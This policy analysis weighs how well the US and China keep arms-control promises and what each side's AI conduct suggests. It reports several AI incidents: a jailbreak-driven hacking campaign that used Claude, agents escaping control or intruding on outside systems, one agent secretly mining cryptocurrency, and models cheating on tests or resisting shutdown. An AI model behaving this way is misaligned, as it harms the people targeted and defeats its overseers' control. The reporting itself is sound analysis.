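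Unlike the treaty banning biological weapons, the treaty banning chemical weapons has inspectors. China declared in 1997 that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had dismantled it. International inspectors had visited more than 500 times by 2024 and verified the dismantling, according to Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, and American accusations have faded since 2003. Inspectors can confirm only what a country declares, and US officials still worry about Chinese interest in drug-based agents. Even so, China admitted to a past programme under this treaty, which it has never done under the biological weapons treaty. The United States also destroyed its chemical weapons under inspection, but it finished in 2023, 11 years after its final deadline.

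### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

The most serious recent charge against China is that it secretly tested a nuclear weapon. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing larger ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its test-ban obligations. In 2019 the State Department had raised only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site in the north-west.

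China's legal obligation is weaker than that of a full treaty member. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because countries including China and the United States have not ratified it. But *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German think tank SWP, points out that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. China has also declared a moratorium on testing. The treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows experiments that stop short of one. The United States has carried out 34 such experiments since 1992.

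The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave the time of the alleged test as 09:18 UTC. Floyd then confirmed that the sensors had picked up two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) includes both of Floyd's statements. They are compatible because the events were too small for the network to identify their cause. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the two events were "far below that level", according to CTBTO (2026).

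Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the mix of seismic waves fit an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Six days after his first remarks, Yeaw himself spoke of a "probable explosion", according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

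Even if it was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. SWP reports that the State Department puts the yield at about 10 tonnes of TNT. Christopher Wright, a nuclear analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thinks a few tonnes of ordinary explosive could have produced the same shaking.

DiNanno answers that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In hard rock this can shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so an apparent 10 tonnes could be a real explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes. SWP argues that a yield that large strongly suggests a nuclear weapon. But the larger figure depends on assuming that there was a cavity, which is what someone hiding a nuclear test would need, so it isn't separate evidence that there was a test.

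SWP also thinks the second signal could be the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapse if they were accurate. They may not be, because weak signals are hard to locate.

Small shocks are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's old recordings with a more sensitive method, comparing faint signals with the traces of known events nearby. He found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested to him that most came from mining or industry. His search does not identify the 09:18 signal, and he notes that a cavity some 20 metres in radius could in principle hide a test of about a kilotonne, although radioactive gas might leak out. CSIS's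 *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the charge.

Beijing calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. The timing gives it some reason to suspect a pretext. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, though his energy secretary said this would not include nuclear explosions. By August 2026 Yeaw was citing the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations for explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. American intelligence has also been wrong before. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

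But China could do much more to clear itself. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from nearer the site that could settle the question. China has not released any. Both China and Russia turned down the Biden administration's invitation to visit the American test site. Yeaw says that China also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. China might refuse even if it had nothing to hide, since a country with a smaller arsenal gains more from secrecy. But China also has more to gain from testing, because it carried out so few tests before 1996.

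The charge is therefore plausible but unproven, and the United States seems to be trying to resolve it. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, describes confidential talks in which American officials proposed radiation and seismic sensors at the site and advance notice of missile launches. Another round of talks was due in October.

### Promises about what China sells

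China's export pledges have a longer history and have mostly grown stricter. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Washington held off on sanctions after Beijing said in May 1996 that it would not help nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. The promise was specific, though not legally binding, and China seems to have largely kept it. China has since built several reactors in Pakistan, and inspectors can visit them. American officials objected that the later ones broke the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that China joined in 2004. Beijing replied that it had agreed to supply them before it joined.

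China also mostly kept its 1997 promise to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It dropped its plan to supply a uranium conversion plant, though Iran later built one with the help of Chinese designs.

China's record on missiles is worse. In 1992 it promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the State Department describes as voluntary, non-binding and without any means of checking compliance. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 missile parts sent to Pakistan. China made a clearer promise in 1994 and a broader one in November 2000, when it said it would not help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Within a year the United States had sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. In 2002 China published export rules that Chinese companies had to follow.

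China largely stopped selling complete missiles to countries such as Pakistan, but parts and materials kept getting out. In 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China for supplying goods that could help Iran, North Korea and Syria with missiles, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022). The sanctions do not show whether Beijing approved such sales, ignored them or failed to catch them. American hawks tend to assume it approved them, since the Chinese government watches its companies closely when it wants to. But any government would struggle to stop a small trader who ships carbon fibre under a false label, and American chips reach China in much the same way.

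### Two promises from September 2015

Xi made two promises at the White House on 25 September 2015 that American hawks still bring up. In one, he and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was political and covered only theft with that motive, so it did not prohibit ordinary spying. Chinese hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government, which the agreement would not have prohibited.

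The best public count of what happened next is in *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 hacker groups that it believed were based in China or working for China. It saw more than 60 break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by May 2016. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Another American firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempts on seven companies in the first three weeks, starting the day after the two presidents spoke.

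FireEye found that Chinese hacking began to fall in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise, so the agreement can't be the only cause. Washington had just indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and his crackdown on corruption probably targeted officers who stole secrets for private customers. Hacking also seems to have shifted from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose staff are more careful, so some of the fall may be hacking that FireEye didn't detect.

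Threats seem to have mattered more than goodwill. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking, and Beijing soon sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. The promise probably also suited Xi, who already wanted more control over his hackers. That would explain why he agreed so quickly, and why the restraint did not last once relations worsened. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with stealing secrets from dozens of companies.

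Beijing denies this and accuses the United States of hacking on a larger scale, including an attack on its national time service, an accusation it made public in October 2025. But its accusations are mostly about spying and sabotage. It has published little evidence that American agencies stole secrets for American companies, which is the only thing the agreement ruled out.

Xi's other promise that day concerned the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China had been building artificial islands on reefs that its neighbours also claim. He said at a Rose Garden press conference that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" there. This was a spoken statement of intention that did not define "militarization", and Chinese diplomats had said months earlier that the islands would also serve defensive military needs.

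China had installed anti-aircraft guns by late 2016 and, according to American intelligence reported by CNBC, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles by 2018. In 2022 the American commander in the Pacific said that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands. Commercial satellites photographed the runways, hangars and guns, so the build-up is not seriously in doubt, although the missiles are harder to see. Beijing says that it has only put limited defences on its own territory and that American naval patrols are the real militarisation. Xi's statement turned out to be false on any ordinary meaning of "militarise". It may have been sincere at the time, but it was vague enough to carry little risk for him whether he meant it or not.

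### Calls that nobody answered

Chinese officials also treat contact as something to give or withhold. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. The two countries later set up a military hotline, but Kurt Campbell, Biden's adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used it, it had "rung in an empty room". When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call the same day, and his Chinese counterpart refused.

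China has suspended talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House, visited the island, China cancelled three kinds of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had begun eight months earlier, because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

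Most of this broke no promise, because an agreement to set up a channel seldom obliges anyone to answer it. One reason for the silence is that Chinese officers worry a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and planes to take more risks near China's coast. On that view, not answering keeps the Americans careful. But this works best in a crisis, when a channel is most needed.

Washington does this as well, if less often. It suspended military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its secretary of state put off a trip to Beijing over the balloon. China's refusal to talk has not been permanent. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that Beijing had refused to discuss cutting nuclear weapons, according to Report's *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts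 in Geneva* (2026) reported that the two sides were due to discuss such weapons that February, and the confidential talks on testing were under way by September. A hotline for AI incidents could also be useful between crises but go unanswered during one, unless the two governments agree in advance to keep it open whatever happens over Taiwan.

### What Washington has walked away from

| Agreement | Legal force | How American participation ended | Main reason given |
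|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty on missile defences, 1972 | Treaty | Withdrew in June 2002 after six months' notice | The need to defend against states such as North Korea |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987 | Treaty | Withdrew in August 2019 after six months' notice | A Russian missile that broke the limits |
| Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, 1992 | Treaty | Withdrew in November 2020 after six months' notice | Russian restrictions on flights |
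| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment, endorsed by the UN Security Council | Abandoned in May 2018 | Terms that Trump thought too weak |
| New START on long-range weapons, 2010 | Treaty | Expired in February 2026 | No limits on China or on many Russian weapons |

In three of these cases, the United States followed the agreement's rules for leaving. For Open Skies, however, Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, and the Trump administration treated that law as unconstitutional. New START expired because it allowed only one extension, which Biden had used in 2021. Nobody has shown that the United States secretly broke any of the five.

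China was a party to only one of these agreements, the Iran deal, but several of the withdrawals affected it directly. The ABM Treaty had stopped the United States from building a national missile shield. A shield that Russia could easily overwhelm might stop much of China's smaller arsenal, and Chinese experts often cite American missile defences as a reason for their country's nuclear build-up. The INF Treaty had barred the United States from placing medium-range missiles on land within reach of China. The Pentagon tested such a missile 16 days after the treaty ended, and in 2024 the army took a launcher for them to the Philippines.

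American officials have a good defense of the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. NATO governments agreed that Russia was cheating, and staying in a treaty while the other side cheats does not enforce it. By 2019 the United States had spent about six years trying to persuade Russia to comply again. The case for leaving the Open Skies Treaty is weaker, since most of the allies wanted to stay and deal with Russia's restrictions from within the treaty.

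The United States has no such defence for leaving the Iran deal. International inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran had already shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and it could not quickly undo either step. Trump left because he thought the terms were bad, then threatened penalties against foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that kept trading with Iran. Chinese officials, who had taken part in the negotiations, saw him abandon an agreement that Iran was keeping, and he is now negotiating with them about AI.

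The end of New START worries Beijing for a different reason, which is that, as Beijing sees it, Washington ended a limit on its own weapons and cited China as a reason. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 but offered to keep respecting the limits. Washington refused to do the same, partly because the limits left out China's growing arsenal, according to The Washington Times (2026). Russia then said it would hold its forces steady if the United States did. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, found it unclear whether the two had reached an informal understanding, and Yeaw said he knew of none.

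### American promises to China

Chinese officials most resent how the United States has kept a commitment it made in a joint communiqué of August 1982. The Reagan administration stated that it "does not seek to carry out a long-term policy of arms sales" to Taiwan, that it would not sell better or more weapons than in recent years, and that it meant to reduce the sales gradually. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, and large sales have continued under presidents of both parties.

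The US government does not regard the communiqué as legally binding. It says the promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan, as Reagan wrote in an internal memo at the time. China's military build-up opposite the island gives that argument force. But the condition is much less explicit in the published text than in the memo, and a Chinese reader can fairly compare the communiqué with Xi's statement on the Spratlys. In each case a president gave a reassurance about a military matter, worded loosely enough that his government could later deny breaking it, and his country then did roughly what the other side had understood him to rule out.

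Washington's chip controls have been badly timed more than they have broken promises. Besides the affiliates rule and the rule on overseas data centres, Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi met in California, and again in December 2024, about two weeks after they met in Lima. Two administrations did this, so Beijing cannot attribute it to Trump's temperament. But neither had published a promise to refrain from new controls, and Beijing knew that American officials regarded the controls as separate from the talks. A Chinese negotiator can reasonably conclude that talks won't protect China from new restrictions, but not that Washington breaks agreements.

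### Which promises have held

| Promise | Could the other side check it? | Did keeping it suit the promiser? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: give up chemical weapons | Yes, through inspectors | Yes, the programme was small and old | Held, as far as inspectors can tell |
| China: no new nuclear work with Iran | Fairly well | Yes, it wanted American reactors | Mostly held |
| China: no help with nuclear-capable missiles | Poorly | Only in part | Partly held |
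| China: no commercial hacking | Poorly | For a while | Held in part for about two years |
| China: no militarising of the Spratlys | Yes, by satellite | No | Failed in the open |
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons | No | Its leaders thought not | Failed in secret |
| United States: limits on missile defences | Yes | For about 30 years | Held, then ended with notice |
| United States: lift sanctions on Iran | Yes | Not in Trump's opinion | Held until 2018, then abandoned |

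The United States and China have both mostly kept promises that suited the government making them. This claim would be circular if the only evidence that a promise didn't suit a government were that the government broke it. In several of these cases, however, there is evidence from before the outcome. China wanted the American reactors before it made its promise on Iran, and Trump had attacked the Iran deal throughout his 2016 campaign.

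A government may break a promise even when it is easy to check. China's January 2020 trade deal with Trump set dollar targets for Chinese purchases that anyone could compare with customs figures. China bought about 58% of what it had promised over the two years the deal's targets covered, according to Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The pandemic explains some of the gap, but the targets had been unrealistic from the start. The case gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about trade agreements, though the shortfall was public.

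Checking helps a government learn early that a promise has been broken, so that it can at least stop keeping its own side of the bargain. Washington knew about the missed purchases within months and about the guns on the Spratlys almost as soon as China installed them. By contrast, the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for some 17 years before Moscow admitted it, and the argument over the 2020 signal may never be settled.

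Hawks have stronger evidence of China's secrecy than of its cheating. The public evidence that China secretly breached a binding arms-control treaty consists mainly of the American judgement about biological weapons in the 1980s, which Beijing denies and has never let anyone test. The Soviet record is much worse, but China's offers limited reassurance because China has accepted few binding limits on its own weapons and so has had few to break. The American record gives Chinese doves similarly limited reassurance. They can tell their colleagues that the United States usually gives notice before it leaves an agreement, but four of the five agreements in the table of American exits ended under Trump.

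## What each side's conduct on AI shows

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a serious limit on AI, so neither has a record of keeping or breaking one. Officials on each side have to judge how the other might behave under a limit from what it already does with AI. This evidence is more recent than the record on missiles and biological weapons, but it is easy to misread, because a government that wants to dominate its rival and one that only fears being dominated would both build huge data centres and train models that can hack.

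### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Americans treat AI as a winner-takes-all race, while Beijing assumes that Chinese industry would soon catch up even if the United States built superintelligence first. China did catch up in smartphones and electric cars. If Chinese leaders instead expected the first superintelligent system to give its owner a permanent lead, they would have a strong reason to cheat on any limit.

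Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and sets no target for superintelligence. But this practical approach is still competitive. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, wants the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the investment bubble behind it to burst.

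Some Chinese companies have the same ambitions as American ones. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most mental work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. A year later, according to Xinhua, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Twenty gigawatts is roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, though much of the capacity would serve ordinary cloud customers.

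China's chip shortage makes its intentions harder to read, because a government that lacks the chips to race looks much like one that has no wish to. In September 2025 Huawei promised a cluster of more than 520,000 new AI chips for 2026. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* compared this with a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China's main supplier would make enough advanced memory that year for at most 300,000 units of an older Huawei chip.

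Beijing's attitude to foreign chips is a better clue. The authorities reportedly told companies that month to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them. A government trying to advance AI as fast as possible would probably have taken every chip it could get. But few Chinese companies seem to have wanted that chip, and SemiAnalysis suspected Beijing was bluffing to get Washington to offer a better one.

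On balance, China seems to be trying hard to catch up and to spread its AI everywhere, without staking everything on superintelligence, though that could change. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, already calls AI the main battleground of technological competition, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. He also wrote that whichever army uses algorithms to see and strike more precisely will control the battlefield.

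### What Beijing said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this two days later, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development".

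Guo never said that China would refuse to slow down, though some outlets reported his comments as a flat rejection of a slowdown. Amodei had also asked Washington in his essay to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) points out, and Guo may have been reacting mainly to that. The next day Guo was milder. He said that China wanted to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from "getting out of control" and that no country or company could find the solution alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

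American hawks can fairly say that Beijing passed up an easy chance to support restraint. But so did Trump, who called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Nobody with the authority to bind American companies offered Beijing a mutual slowdown, so Beijing's reply is weak evidence of how it would answer a real offer.

Chinese commentators also doubt the motives of the companies that give the warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world's main laboratories to slow or pause development because AI might soon improve itself without human help. Chen Jing, a commentator in Global Times, noted that the company had filed to sell shares three days earlier, at a valuation of $965 billion. He considered self-improving AI speculative and the talk of danger a form of branding. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier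 Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed to the timing. The suspicion is understandable, but a company about to sell shares has good reason not to tell investors that it wants to slow down.

### Safety rules and content rules in China

China has more binding rules on chatbots than the United States has at the federal level, but most of them concern what a chatbot may say. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard on preparing for the official assessment lists 31 risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations and inciting subversion. It also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The list of risks does not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

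Those dangers appear in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary for companies. The 2025 edition also calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes. Sheehan and Singer (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025) saw that edition as a sign that Chinese experts are increasingly concerned about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models.

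The standards committee released a third edition on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This edition has much more on AI agents. It recommends that companies give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it, according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. The edition also discusses models that have cheated on tests or resisted being shut down.

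The third edition mixes these subjects with political ones. It covers content that threatens the state's ideology and treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk built into AI, because the controls can cut off supplies. Chinese negotiators could therefore ask for relief from chip controls in the name of safety. American negotiators would do better to discuss specific dangers, such as an agent that copies itself to outside computers, than to assume that "AI safety" means the same thing to both sides.

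Loss of control may still be a low priority for China in practice. A major state-affiliated think tank rated it a medium-to-low priority in a report because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a plan for handling severe risks, but missed the February 2025 deadline.

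Outside tests in 2025 found weak safeguards. Cisco, an American technology company, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each measured how often a model obeyed harmful requests when the tester used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's refusals. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded companies on their overall safety practices.

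| Test | Chinese result | American result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025: harmful requests obeyed | 100% (DeepSeek R1) | 26% (OpenAI's o1-preview) to 96% (Meta's Llama 3.1) |
| CAISI, September 2025: malicious requests obeyed | 94% (a later version of R1) | 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025: grades | D for DeepSeek and Z.ai, D− for Alibaba | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Meta and xAI |

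CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that Chinese models are unsafe, but Cisco got a similar result for DeepSeek. Meta's model did almost as badly in Cisco's test, so poor safeguards are not unique to China. The tests also used models that Chinese companies have since replaced. Jailbreak tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, which has little to do with whether the model might escape its developer's control.

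Chinese regulators have made companies filter political content quite reliably, so they could probably make companies block help with weapons too if they gave it the same priority. Their failure to do so suggests neglect more than hostility. An agreement on testing for weapons risks would therefore require something new of Beijing, and also of Washington, whose September 2026 accord with AI companies was voluntary.

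### Copying American models

American officials' most detailed complaint about Chinese AI companies is that they distil American models without permission and hide it. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The practice is ordinary in itself. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained in Senate testimony that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones (Toner 2026).

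According to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

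The White House took up the charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract American AI capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The security association ASIS International reported that he also warned they could strip safeguards from the copied models. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).

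On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. They described resellers who hide where requests come from and prompts that make a model reveal reasoning its owner keeps secret, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

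*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) is the fullest Chinese reply. The ministry said the charge had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation normal, claimed that American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and objected to user agreements that exclude whole countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue.

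The ministry's reply does not address the fake accounts. Its comparison is also weak, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to reuse, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from training rival models on theirs. The accusers have something to gain, and outsiders cannot examine most of their evidence. Still, several companies and agencies have described similar methods in detail, so large-scale copying probably happened.

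The implications of the copying for arms control are less clear. The companies broke private contracts, and Beijing had not promised to stop them. Even if Beijing knew about the copying, that would not show that it directed it, though a government that knew and did nothing might also ignore a company that broke an AI agreement.

The three agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have no better models to copy. This undercuts the argument that China would race ahead during a pause, although Chinese companies would still have time to close the remaining gap.

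### Smuggled chips and a hacking campaign

Smugglers have also supplied Chinese buyers with banned chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the total. Some individual cases are better established. In October 2025, a Houston businessman pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The suspicions about Megaspeed are larger but unproven.

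Beijing regards the export controls as illegitimate and never promised to enforce them, so chip smuggling is poor evidence that Beijing would break its own promises. Smuggling matters more for verification, because an inspector who counted only the chips that China bought legally would miss the smuggled ones.

The espionage charge involves the Chinese state more directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and broke the work into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only a few of the decisions. The hackers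 got into a small number of targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with Anthropic's report and that China opposes hacking. Independent security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they would need to check its account. The company also supports tighter controls on China, though it had little to gain from showing that hackers could use its own product in attacks.

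If Anthropic is right, the campaign shows that Chinese intelligence will use whatever AI it can get, but not that China broke a promise on AI. The campaign might have breached Xi's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, but only if the hackers wanted secrets for Chinese companies, which Anthropic did not establish. American intelligence agencies would probably use such a tool too.

### What Chinese officials see in American conduct

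American leaders say openly that they want to win the AI race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* and set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to etnet, Trump said on 13 September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because whoever wins in AI wins overall. A Chinese official who took him at his word would expect Washington to treat any agreement as a way to protect its lead.

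Export controls make this view easier to hold. In a story carried by KPBS, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would consist of with a country that restricts its compute. An American hawk could answer that the United States and the Soviet Union denied each other technology throughout the Cold War and still signed agreements. But the Soviet Union made its own warheads, whereas Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips for much of their best work.

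American companies also withhold models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services because their work might serve hostile militaries and intelligence agencies, Global Times reported. Foreign users lost access to some US models in June 2026. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worry that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos against their country, and ask why China cannot have it for normal purposes. Chen, the state security minister, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks that endangers China's critical infrastructure.

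Some of that fear is reasonable. Safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed that with suitable tools it could discover unknown software flaws without step-by-step human guidance. Companies keep such models from most users because hackers could misuse them, but this leaves Chinese hospitals and power companies without tools that American ones may use to repair their networks. This is a security dilemma, because the restriction that protects the United States makes China less safe.

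Other Chinese accusations are harder to assess. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, accused Claude of covertly monitoring users. It also demanded that Washington prove, before any substantive talks, that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. That demand was awkward for American negotiators, whose government had few such rules.

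### Agents that got out

In 2026 American laboratories repeatedly lost control of agents they were testing. The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest known case. In September Anthropic disclosed another, in which one of its models got into an outside organisation's computers without permission during a security test. OpenAI cancelled the next version of Astra at the end of that month because it had not met the company's safety standards.

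The most telling case for Beijing may be Australia's, where an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of the national health insurance system in June and opened non-public files. The Australian government said OpenAI did not tell it until September. If a close American ally waited about three months, Chinese officials have little reason to expect a faster warning unless the incident channel comes with a firm duty to report.

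Each side may also wonder whether an intrusion by the other's AI was an accident. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese investigators would see a skilled attack from American servers and hear from Washington that nobody had ordered it. They would have no easy way to check that claim. American investigators would face the same problem if the agent were Chinese.

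American hawks can point out that the public knows about these incidents largely because American companies disclosed them. Chinese companies have disclosed far less, either because their agents have had fewer accidents or because the companies have not reported them. In at least one public case, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Such accidents are useful common ground for the AI dialogue, since each side could describe one of its own without accusing the other.

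### How badly the two sides misread each other

Each side may be wrong about what the other wants. If Chan is right, Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence, although some Americans expect it to and are preparing for that race. Chinese commentators who dismiss American warnings as marketing may be underestimating how sincere they are, since some of the people who give them have left well-paid jobs to do so.

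Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek studied this kind of misreading in *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments with the public in both countries. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both. People were slow to see how their own country's defensive moves look to the other side. Asking them to take the other country's point of view did not reliably correct this, and it could backfire when they felt threatened.

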